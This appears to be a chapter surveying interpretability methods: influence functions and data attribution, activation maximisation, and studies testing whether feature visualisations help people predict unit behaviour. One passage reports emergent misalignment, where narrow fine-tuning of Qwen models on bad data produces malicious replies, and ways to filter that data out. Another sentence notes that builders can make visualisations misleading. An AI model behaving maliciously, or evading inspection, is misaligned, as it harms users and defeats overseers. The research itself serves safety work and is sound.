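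None of these experiments could check whether the top texts were the source of what the model had learned. Sindlinger and colleagues made this check possible by training two GPT-2-type models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences that carried a chosen property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact. They then kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The second model probably failed on those items because the sentences had been removed, although each model was trained only once and some of the differences may be due to chance.

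They repeated this for corpora of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each test item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and they ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The table gives the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that carried the property, for the best of three influence methods and the largest models:

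| Property | Example | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% | about the same |
| Words that need a negation | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% | 100% |
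| Facts, general corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% | lower |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts. Cosine similarity of gradients, which does not correct for curvature, was consistently the weakest.

The 86% comes only from the minority of test items that the second model got wrong, because removing the relevant sentences didn't lower accuracy to about chance for quantifiers after "there", as it did for the other three patterns. The filter may have missed some of those sentences. BM25 scored perfectly because the two sentences differ only in the pronoun, so any text containing "himself" is a match. It did poorly on facts for a similar reason. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 found texts that mention France but not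 necessarily Paris. It did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone, so the table doesn't contradict Chang and colleagues.

Facts were also harder to isolate. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, which left 52 facts to test for the general corpus and 261 for Wikipedia. Some answers improved. For example, removing the sentences about Warsaw stopped "Warsaw" from competing with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

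In the Wikipedia-trained model, 66% of the top ten texts for a fact named only one of its two entities, and 19% named both. Sindlinger and colleagues counted texts that named only one entity as misses. But for entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions, they had also removed sentences that named the entity alone, so some of the misses may be sentences whose removal helped make the second model lose the fact.

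Retrieved sentences that lacked the grammatical feature being tested were often relevant too. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but the model could still learn from it to use a masculine pronoun for "boy". Only retraining the model can show whether such sentences matter.

### Evidence that lacks the pattern

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did that retraining for 15 grammatical patterns. They trained five small models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by influence on each pattern. For each pattern, they set aside every sentence that contained it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They trained new models without those sentences, and others without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

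Removing the influential sentences caused an extra loss of accuracy for every pattern in every model, ranging from 3 to 44 percentage points with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest reduced accuracy less, as did removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern, which was tried for the five patterns common enough to allow it. Removing the sentences chosen for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points and on other patterns by a median of 0.3.

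This is the best evidence so far that influence rankings for language models identify causes that a search for the pattern would miss. It also changes how to interpret Sindlinger and colleagues' percentages, because a top-ranked sentence without the property isn't necessarily an error. Dai and colleagues found that sentences containing the pattern made up at most 34% of the top 60,000, and under 19% for 14 of the 15 patterns.

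However, the result applies to large groups of sentences and may not hold for any single one. The damage was greatest for patterns the models had barely learned, where removing almost any supporting text may be enough to make a model lose the pattern. The models also had only 67 million parameters. The experiment used 270 models and about 5,700 hours of GPU time, so nobody is likely to repeat it soon on a large model.

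### Tracing a concept

All these methods start from a particular piece of text, and the ranking can latch on to its incidental words. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trace a concept instead. They take a direction $v$ in one layer that tracks, for example, how malicious a reply is, and replace the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of the activation along that direction:

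$$\nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot h(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z, \theta)$$

where $h(x)$ is the layer's activation on the query $x$. In one case, a model had given violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy laws. Ordinary influence functions pointed to groups of training texts about legal terms and tax relief. The concept version pointed to texts about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

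Kowal and colleagues tested the idea on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, removed the highest-scoring examples, and retrained. All the methods could reduce the malicious behaviour, and the concept version worked best on all four datasets.

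It takes about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, which is no faster than ordinary influence. A simpler filter takes 57 seconds. It multiplies the activation on each training example by $v$, without using gradients, so it measures only whether the example resembles the concept. The filter did about as well on some datasets, but it sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were very different from the behaviour they caused, such as mistakes in school mathematics that led to malicious replies.

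On a real collection of conversations, though, the simple filter gave the best results, without any estimate of influence. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its score for malicious behaviour from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that the filter rated safest also gave 67 for following instructions, but 0.8 for malicious behaviour. Both methods also require knowing which concept to look for and finding its direction in the model first.

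### Debugging, data selection and credit

Influence rankings can help developers decide which training examples to check when debugging a model. Kachler and colleagues hid 66 toxic examples among 10,000 conversations and tested how well different methods ranked them, using a measure on which random order scores about 0.007 and a perfect ranking scores 1. LESS, an influence method that uses the gradients of a small set of added parameters, scored 0.659, while BM25, which matches keywords, scored 0.292. DataInf, an influence method that adds an approximate inverse Hessian, scored only 0.152, so the choice of influence method can matter more than the choice between influence and keywords. Kachler and colleagues also trained a small text model to imitate influence rankings. It scored 0.646 in less than a tenth of the time LESS took, even including its own training, but it does much worse on kinds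 of text it wasn't trained on.

An engineer who finds a suspicious training example still has to test it, and deleting it may not be the right test. Luo and colleagues studied whether models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer, and found that rewriting the answers in influential examples worked better than deleting the examples. They rewrote only 2.5% of the fine-tuning data. One of the examples that supposedly taught a model to decline was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. The influence ranking was useful for deciding which examples to edit, even though it predicted the effects of deletion poorly.

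Influence estimates can be less accurate when they are used to select training data, because the selected group can be good even if some individual estimates are wrong. Results from Kowal and colleagues and from Dai and colleagues support using influence to select data for small models and for fine-tuning. Simple filters sometimes work as well, so an engineer should try one first.

Paying authors according to their influence on a model is much harder to justify, because the amount each author received would depend heavily on the method used to measure influence. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's activations, a separate model of text similarity, or only shared words. Rankings from gradients and from text similarity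 were almost uncorrelated. The correlation was negligible even between rankings from gradient similarity with and without the inverse Hessian.

Schoenegger and Roth are more optimistic about methods of the same kind, because one method's scores could usually predict which of two texts another method would rank higher. But they fitted the predictions separately for each query, and the fitted weight could be negative. Two methods that rank texts in exactly opposite orders would therefore count as perfectly predictable from each other, so this predictability doesn't help an author whose payment depends on the order. They also warn that somebody acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

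Paying authors fairly would also require knowing how much each text contributed, and cosine scores discard part of that information. It would require searching the whole training set too, but most of these studies searched only a sample, so an author whose work fell outside it would receive nothing. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on such scores could lead to unfair compensation and unwarranted blame. If an author only wants a citation when a model repeats a fact from their work, keyword search takes less computation and, in the largest test so far, was more accurate, but it can't show that the model learned the fact from that author.

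## Activation maximisation: finding the input a unit prefers

Attributions and influence scores explain particular outputs of a network. Activation maximisation, also called feature visualisation, starts from a unit and searches for the input that makes it respond most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, posed the search as an optimisation problem. If $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on the input $x$, with the network's parameters held fixed, the preferred input is

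$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert \le \rho}\; a(x)$$

Without the limit $\rho$ on the input's length, many units have no preferred input. For example, doubling the input to a linear unit doubles its response.

### Gradient ascent on the input

Erhan and colleagues use the same tools as training, but they change the input instead of the parameters:

1. Fill the input with random values.
2. Find the gradient $\nabla_x a(x)$ with one backward pass.
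3. Move the input a small step uphill, $x \leftarrow x + \eta \nabla_x a(x)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
4. Rescale the input to the length $\rho$, for which they use the average length of the examples in the dataset.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation stops rising.

For a linear unit with weights (3, 4), the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Suppose inputs can have length at most 1 and the search starts at (1, 0), where the response is 3. A step of $\eta = 0.1$ leads to (1.3, 0.4), and rescaling to length 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29), with a response of 4.04. Two more steps raise the response to 4.56 and then 4.80, and the search converges to (0.6, 0.8), where the response is 5. This input is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and the same holds for any linear unit under this limit.

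A unit that returns the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$ has two preferred inputs. Its gradient is (1, 0) where $x_1$ is larger and (0, 1) where $x_2$ is larger, so a search from (0.5, 0.3) ends at (1, 0) and a search from (0.3, 0.5) ends at (0, 1). The response is 1 at both endpoints. When searches from different starting points give different results, Erhan and colleagues suggest averaging the results, keeping the best or showing them all. Here it is better to show both, because the average, (0.5, 0.5), gets a response of only 0.5, and keeping one result leaves out the other.

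A search can also fail to start. In the toy network "both", the neuron receives 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.6 at (0.2, 0.2), so it is inactive, its slope is zero and the input never moves. Erhan and colleagues avoid this by maximising the sum that enters a neuron, before the non-linear function. In this example, the slope of that sum is (1, 1), so the input can move.

They tried the method on networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. To their surprise, most of the nine random starts for a unit led to roughly the same picture, even in the third layer. On 20-by-20-pixel patches, the search no longer converged on a single picture.

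Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to the classes of an ImageNet classifier. They replaced the fixed length with a penalty:

$$\arg\max_x\; f_c(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$$

For the linear unit with weights (3, 4), the optimal input is $(3, 4)/(2\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 2.5$ gives (0.6, 0.8) again and $\lambda = 1$ gives (1.5, 2).

### Why the result looks like noise

An unconstrained search over inputs the size of a photograph usually ends in an image that looks like noise, although the unit responds to it strongly. Suppose a unit has a slope of 0.01 at half of an image's 150,000 features and −0.01 at the other half, scattered at random. Changing every feature by 0.01 in the direction of its slope raises the activation by 15. Brightening the whole image by 0.01 leaves the activation unchanged, because the increases and decreases cancel. The change that raises the activation fastest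 is therefore a fine speckle, much as in adversarial examples.

The network's architecture can also add patterns to the optimised image. Many networks have filters that move across the image two pixels at a time. If such a filter is three pixels wide, every second pixel along a row is covered twice and the others once, so with equal weights the gradient is twice as large at the pixels covered twice. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, think this explains an important part of the noise, but they say that nobody fully understands the noise.

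The speckle does activate the unit, so it is a valid result of the search. But it is of little use to someone who wants to know what activates the unit in photographs, so most later work tries to keep the search closer to natural images.

### Penalties, shifts and frequencies

One remedy penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty is the same for the rows (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), because they have the same length as vectors, but the squared differences between neighbours add up to 3 in the first row and 1 in the second. Blurring the picture slightly after every step has a similar effect. Neighbouring pixels in real images are usually alike except at edges, so both remedies weaken edges along with the noise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such constraints to get more recognisable pictures.

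A second remedy looks for an input that still activates the unit after a small random shift, rotation or change of scale $\tau$:

$$\arg\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[a(\tau(x))\big]$$

A unit with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) responds with 2 to the stripes (1, 0, 1, 0). If the stripes move by one pixel, the response is −2, so the average over the two positions is 0. The assumption is that such changes preserve whatever matters to the unit. Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, rescaled them by up to 5% and rotated them by up to 5 degrees.

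They also changed the quantities that the search adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail. In natural photographs the low frequencies are much stronger. Olah and colleagues adjust a number $z_k$ for each frequency $k$ and multiply it by a weight $w_k$, which is larger for lower frequencies, before converting the result to pixels:

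$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds up the waves. The weight multiplies both the slope and the conversion, so if a broad wave has a weight of 1 and a fine one has a weight of 0.1, the same slope before weighting moves the broad wave 100 times as far.

This changes how quickly the search approaches different images, but not which image is best. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps and note that the activation seems to keep improving with exponentially more steps. The resulting image therefore depends partly on where the search began and when it stopped.

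The method works less well on newer networks. In pictures it produced for a vision transformer, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found far more high-frequency energy than in natural images. Their own method, MACO, sets the magnitude $r$ of each wave to its average over a set of natural images and lets the search change only the phase $\varphi$, the position of the wave's peaks:

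$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

An image of two pixels has two components, the average of the pixels and half their difference. If the magnitudes of these components are fixed at 0.8 and 0.2, the search can change only their signs, so the pixels must be 1 and 0.6 or −1 and −0.6, in either order. A unit that computes $x_1 - x_2$ therefore cannot exceed 0.4.

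Fel and colleagues justify fixing the magnitudes by citing experiments in which people's recognition of objects depended more on phase than on magnitude. That is a reason to expect images that people can interpret, but it doesn't show that magnitude has no effect on the network. If a vision transformer is more sensitive to fine detail than older networks were, MACO's images won't show it.

### Image generators and the trade-off

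The most realistic pictures come from using a second network, a generator $G$ that has learned to turn a short list of numbers $z$ into a plausible image. The search then maximises $a(G(z))$ over $z$. The 2016 paper *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, which popularised the approach, says in its abstract that the resulting images "look almost real".

Searching through a generator assumes that it can produce what the unit prefers and adds nothing misleading. Suppose a unit responds only to $x_1$. On inputs of length at most 1, a search without the generator finds (1, 0). But if $x_1$ and $x_2$ were always equal in the generator's training photographs, so that it can only produce images in which they are equal, the search ends at (0.71, 0.71). The resulting image has a bright second pixel that the unit ignores, and the response falls from 1 to 0.71.

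The more natural the picture, the more of it may come from the prior, the search's assumptions about images. A search without a prior returns speckle. The other extreme is to skip the search and take the photographs in a dataset that activate the unit most. The lecture slides *Neuron interpretation* (Chen, Covert and Lee, 2022) give the example of a unit that responds to baseballs. Real photographs can't show whether it depends on the ball's shape, colour or stitching, because these always occur together. An engineer can find out by editing out the stitching and running the network again.

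### Choosing the target

The search can maximise any quantity that has a gradient. With $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, the usual choices are:

| Target | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Neuron at one position | $A^k_{ij}$ |
| Channel | $\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$ |
| Whole layer ("DeepDream") | $\sum_{i,j,k} (A^k_{ij})^2$ |
| Direction $v$ in a layer | $v \cdot h(x)$ |
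| Class | $f_c(x)$ |

To find the input that a class unit prefers, most researchers maximise the class's score before the softmax and not its softmax probability, because the probability can rise without any new evidence for the class. If two classes have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73. Lowering the second score to −3 raises that probability to 0.99, though the first score stays the same. Simonyan and colleagues tried both and got clearer pictures from the score. Olah and colleagues saw the same difference, but suggest that the softmax may instead make the search harder.

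Directions matter because a network may represent something with a combination of neurons. When Olah and colleagues added a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics, the search produced a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions also gave pictures that seemed meaningful, but less often than single neurons did.

Vision transformers have no channels in the usual sense, so Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, maximise the sum of one element of the hidden representation over all the image's tokens. They judged by eye that the pictures generated for each class were more diffuse for a transformer than for three convolutional networks.

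*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) tests whether images made by activation maximisation preserve what drove a prediction. For each prediction, the researchers used integrated gradients to select the six neurons that contributed most and ran MACO on their total activation. On their main accuracy score, ResNet-50 reached 0.92 and a vision transformer only 0.11. They then replaced the neurons with directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe a layer's activations using many directions, only a few of which are active at once. This raised the transformer's score to 0.99 but lowered ResNet-50's to 0.83. A poor image may therefore result from the choice of target rather than a failed search.

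### More than one answer

A single picture can mislead even if the search works perfectly. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron whose picture showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. They then generated several pictures at once, using an objective that favoured differences between them. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron mostly responds to fur. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur.

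Their reward compares the pictures' textures. For picture $p$, a matrix $G_p$ records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places, and the search adds the following term to the activations:

$$-\sum_{p} \sum_{q \ne p} \cos(G_p, G_q)$$

The simpler penalty $c\cos(x, y)$ on two inputs $x$ and $y$ shows the benefit and the risk of rewarding diversity. For the unit that returns the larger feature, two copies of (1, 0) score $2 - c$, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 2, so the search finds both preferred inputs. The linear unit with weights (3, 4) has only one preferred input, but with $c = 5$ the penalty still pushes the two inputs apart, until each gets a response of 2.5 instead of 5. Olah and colleagues likewise warn that the reward for diversity can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. Other researchers have started the search from varied photographs instead. Sometimes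 the inputs it finds have nothing in common, as with a neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

In May 2026, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed giving up the single maximum and sampling from a distribution of inputs. Erhan and colleagues had already sampled inputs with a unit switched on in 2009, but only for a kind of network that can generate its own examples. Zhou and colleagues start from the distribution $p$ of natural images and look for the distribution $q$ that stays closest to it while reaching a required average activation $m$:

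$$\min_q\; \text{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; \mathbb{E}_q[a(x)] \ge m \quad\Rightarrow\quad q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. A higher $m$ requires a larger $\beta$. Suppose that 90% of images give an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 2. With $e^\beta = 10$, the three groups have weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 1, so they make up about 32%, 32% and 36% of the sample. With $e^\beta = 100$, they make up 1%, 8% and 91%.

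Selecting images above a threshold is more abrupt. A threshold of 0.9 gives a sample in which 90% of the images have an activation of 1, and raising the threshold to 1 removes them all. Zhou and colleagues argue that such cut-offs favour images that barely qualify. They also prove that, for the same average activation, their distribution is at least as close to natural images as one with a cut-off, though this follows almost directly from how they define their distribution. Their sample can include images that don't activate the unit at all, and these make up a third of the sample when $e^\beta = 10$.

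The samples come from a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise step by step, and are steered towards higher activation. This generator is again a learned prior, so the trade-off between natural pictures and strong responses remains, but the proposal makes the balance explicit in a single number, $\beta$.

### Searching over text

Gradient ascent can't be applied directly to the input of a language model, because text is discrete. Each token enters the network as a fixed list of numbers called its embedding. A small step from one embedding almost never arrives at another, so the search ends at numbers that correspond to no token.

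Rounding to the nearest token can give the wrong answer. Suppose the linear unit with weights (3, 4) reads one token from a vocabulary of three, with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.5). The free search ends at (0.6, 0.8). The nearest token is the third, but the unit's response to it is 3.2, compared with 4 for the second.

Other methods keep to real tokens throughout. A text of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{47}$ possible versions, so nobody can try them all. Even trying every replacement of one token takes about 500,000 runs. The gradient can shorten the list, because the effect of replacing embedding $e$ with $e'$ is roughly

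$$\nabla_e\, a \cdot (e' - e)$$

The search runs the network on the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats. However, slopes are reliable only for small steps, and changing a whole token is a large one, so the best replacement may not be among those tried. The result is also often a string of unrelated tokens, and penalising improbable text brings back the problem of the prior.

Many researchers look through real text instead. A textbook chapter also called *Feature Visualization* describes neurons in a text network that were active at the ends of lines or in web addresses. Researchers found these neurons by studying activations on the training data.

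### Models of the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have applied activation maximisation to networks that predict brain activity. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, fitted a linear model that predicts brain responses, as measured by a scanner, from the activations of Inception v3. They then searched for images that maximise the predicted response of a small volume of cortex or a whole region. Images for face-selective areas contained eyes and mouths, and those for scene-selective areas contained streets and buildings.

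In an artificial network, a researcher can directly measure how strongly a unit responds to the final image. Here the linear model might be wrong about such strange images, so Shinkle and Lescroart showed the images to people in the scanner. In both people in one experiment, four of the five target regions responded more to images made for them than to images made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in one region for the other. In another experiment, images based on four people's predicted responses also worked on four different people, with significant differences in three regions.

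In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) studied a newer model that predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the cortex. Without using an image generator, they maximised a region's predicted activity minus the average elsewhere, because the images otherwise tended to activate many regions at once. The images for successive early visual areas showed progressively larger patterns. Those for an area that responds to motion showed streaks, although every image was still.

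The best image for the fusiform face area had a predicted response of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for the single face photograph used for comparison. Nobody measured either response in a person. A colour version scored slightly higher, at 0.343, but fine texture covered the face. Among repeated searches for the same area, the image with the clearest face did not have the strongest predicted response.

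Bladon and Bent recommend choosing representative images by eye. This makes a figure easier to read, but it weakens the evidence, because someone who already knows that a region responds to faces will choose the image that looks most like a face. In their own figure, they replaced one of the five face-area images with the clearest face the method had produced.

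## Whether a preferred input explains a unit

When activation maximisation produces a picture of an eye, people tend to conclude that the unit detects eyes. This conclusion requires three things to be true. The unit must process ordinary inputs much as it processes the input that activates it most. It must respond to only one kind of thing. And someone who sees the picture must be able to predict how the unit will respond to other inputs, because otherwise the picture has not explained the unit to them.

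### Extreme inputs and ordinary ones

The inputs that give a network's highest and lowest outputs can reveal little about its other outputs, as the toy networks show. If each feature must lie between 0 and 1, the two networks share a highest output of 1, at (1, 1), and a lowest output of 0, at (0, 0). Someone who knows only these inputs and outputs can't tell the networks apart, yet at (0.5, 0.5) "either" outputs 1 and "both" outputs 0. A guess of 0.5 for that input is wrong by 0.5 for each network, and any other guess is further off for one of them.

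Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved a general version of this. Suppose a person knows the inputs where a unit's activation is highest and lowest, and the activation at each. If they guess the midpoint of those two activations for a new input, they will be wrong by at most half the range. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because for any guess there is a network with the same extremes whose activation is at least that far away. The person also can't reliably tell whether the activation on the new input is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

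Knowing that the function is a neural network, that it is piecewise linear, or that it never falls as a feature rises doesn't help predict its output, because the toy networks meet all three conditions. Knowing a limit on the function's steepness helps only if the limit is low, and then only to tell which extreme the output is closer to. Exact prediction is possible if the function is constant or linear in a single feature.

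Even linear functions of several features can't always be identified from their extremes. If each feature ranges from 0 to 1, $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) they output 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. This happens because each feature is limited separately, as pixel values are. Erhan and colleagues instead limited the length of the whole input. A linear unit's preferred input is then its weight vector rescaled, which together with the two extreme activations identifies the unit completely.

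Like the theorem about attribution scores, this one describes the worst case, and training may rarely produce such networks. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested a trained classifier, Inception-V1. They made pictures for the units of its last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. They argue that if the picture for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat. They measured how similar the activations were in each layer, on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0.

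Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the optimised pictures scored about 0 for similarity to photographs of their own class. The network processed the picture for "cat" no more like a photograph of a cat than like one of another class, such as pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. They acknowledge that differences in the earliest layers are harmless, because a picture can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. The low similarity in the middle layers is stronger evidence for their conclusion, since earlier researchers had described those layers as responding to parts of objects. But the experiment tested only class units, in one network and with one way of making pictures, so it does not show how well pictures represent hidden units.

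An input optimised to excite one target can also excite another more strongly. When Bladon and Bent optimised an image for V3, an early visual area, their model predicted a response of 0.179 there and 0.251 in V4, the next area. A network's builder can also make such images misleading while barely changing how the network behaves on ordinary photographs.

### Units with several meanings

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. For example, a layer of two neurons might represent cats by activations of (1, 0), cars by (0, 1) and foxes by (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron then responds with 1 to a cat and 0.7 to a fox. Its preferred input is a cat, and the photographs that activate it most all show cats, so someone who examined only these would miss that the neuron also responds to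 foxes.

Top examples can also mislead because they depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through the language model BERT and listed the ten from each collection that most activated a given neuron in the final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date, such as "On 20 August 2010". Those from novels described people pulling documents, business cards or walkie-talkies out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who looked at only one collection would have found a clear meaning for the neuron.

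Two annotators looked for patterns in lists of sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and 14% of the lists of random sentences. Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. But the annotators also agreed on a pattern in 82% of the lists for random directions in the layer, which there was no reason to think meaningful. A pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents a concept.

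Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region. Suppose two neurons have activations near (3, 5) for questions about songs in one collection and near (3, −5) for sentences with dates in the other, and the first neuron's activation is lower for all other sentences. Each group then activates the first neuron most strongly within its own collection, although that neuron does not distinguish the two groups.

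Pooling the collections would only partly solve the problem, because the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in just 38% of comparisons between two collections. In the other comparisons, all ten sentences would come from one collection, hiding the other's pattern.

Some trends hold more widely. A word became steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction in 27% of the cases tested in the novels and 23% of those in the Wikipedia passages. The trend ran the same way in both collections in about 6% of cases, roughly twice what would be expected if the collections were unrelated. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion should be weaker for neurons that promote one particular next word, because their role is narrower. Its top examples for each neuron came from at least two kinds of text, which is a useful but small check.

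Sparse autoencoders address superposition by learning directions instead of relying on single neurons. In the fox example, a sparse autoencoder would ideally learn all three directions and represent (0.7, 0.7) as one fox, because representing it as a faint cat plus a faint car requires two active directions. Zhou and colleagues, who study such directions in the vision model DINOv3, say that they are often easier to interpret than neurons but that applications to vision models remain limited. In Yamauchi and colleagues' experiment, switching to such directions greatly improved explanations of a vision transformer but worsened those of ResNet-50. Researchers usually label a learned direction by looking at its top examples, so the choice of dataset can still mislead them.

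### Predicting a unit's response

The experiments in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people learn anything from the pictures. Participants saw reference images for a channel of Inception-V1 and were asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The references were either optimised pictures, made by Olah and colleagues' method, or the photographs with the most extreme activations. Ten people took part in the first laboratory experiment and 23 in the second.

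Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task for 323 online participants. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered a square of it in one of two places, chosen so that one copy kept as much of the activation as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. Guessing gives 50% in every row of the table:

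| Task | Optimised pictures | Natural images | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a photograph, first experiment | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Choose a photograph, second experiment | 72% | 91% | – |
| The same with a single reference image | about 65% | 73% | – |
| Choose between covered copies | 68% | 66–67% | 60% |

In the first task, the optimised pictures helped, but real photographs helped more. People were also faster and more confident with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that looked easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones. Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. That is reasonable for that purpose, but it leaves open whether optimised pictures would help people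 more than photographs do when the test images are edited or unusual.

The best argument for optimised pictures is that they can separate what activates a unit from what merely accompanies it. Photographs nearly always show a dog's eyes with the rest of its face, but a picture optimised for a unit that responds to eyes might contain only the eyes.

The task with covered copies was meant to test this, because people must know which part of the photograph matters. Optimised pictures gave no significant advantage over photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Two simple rules that don't use the references, keeping the main object visible and covering the less varied area, each scored 63%.

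However, the covered square was 90 pixels wide, enough to hide an eye and much of the face. Someone who had correctly learned that the unit responds only to eyes would often have made the same choice as someone who thought it responded to faces. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the pictures gave little help with large patches, but weaker evidence about whether they help with finer distinctions.

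In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), over 1,900 online participants did the first task for 767 units from nine vision models. Accuracy with natural images was about 80% for every model, from 7 million parameters to 89 million, although there was reason to expect clearer units in larger models, since having more units reduces the need for each to represent several concepts. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million also made no practical difference. Natural images helped people more than optimised pictures did for every model. The gap was smaller for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, whose optimised pictures helped people significantly more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50.

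The 80% came from the easiest test, in which one photograph was among those that activated the unit most in all of ImageNet and the other was among those that activated it least. For two models, the researchers instead drew the test photographs from slightly less extreme activations, around the 99th percentile on the strong side. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural images and fell almost to chance with optimised ones. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of extreme values, so the strongest images probably didn't trigger a different kind of behaviour. People had learned to recognise the images that activated a unit most without learning much about its ordinary responses.

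### Scoring automatic descriptions

Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception-V1 this way would require more than 200,000 human responses and cost about $25,000. For language models, researchers have largely automated the work. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron and then predict the neuron's activation on every token from the description alone. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In a cheaper test called fuzzing, a language model reads the description and a short text with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit it.

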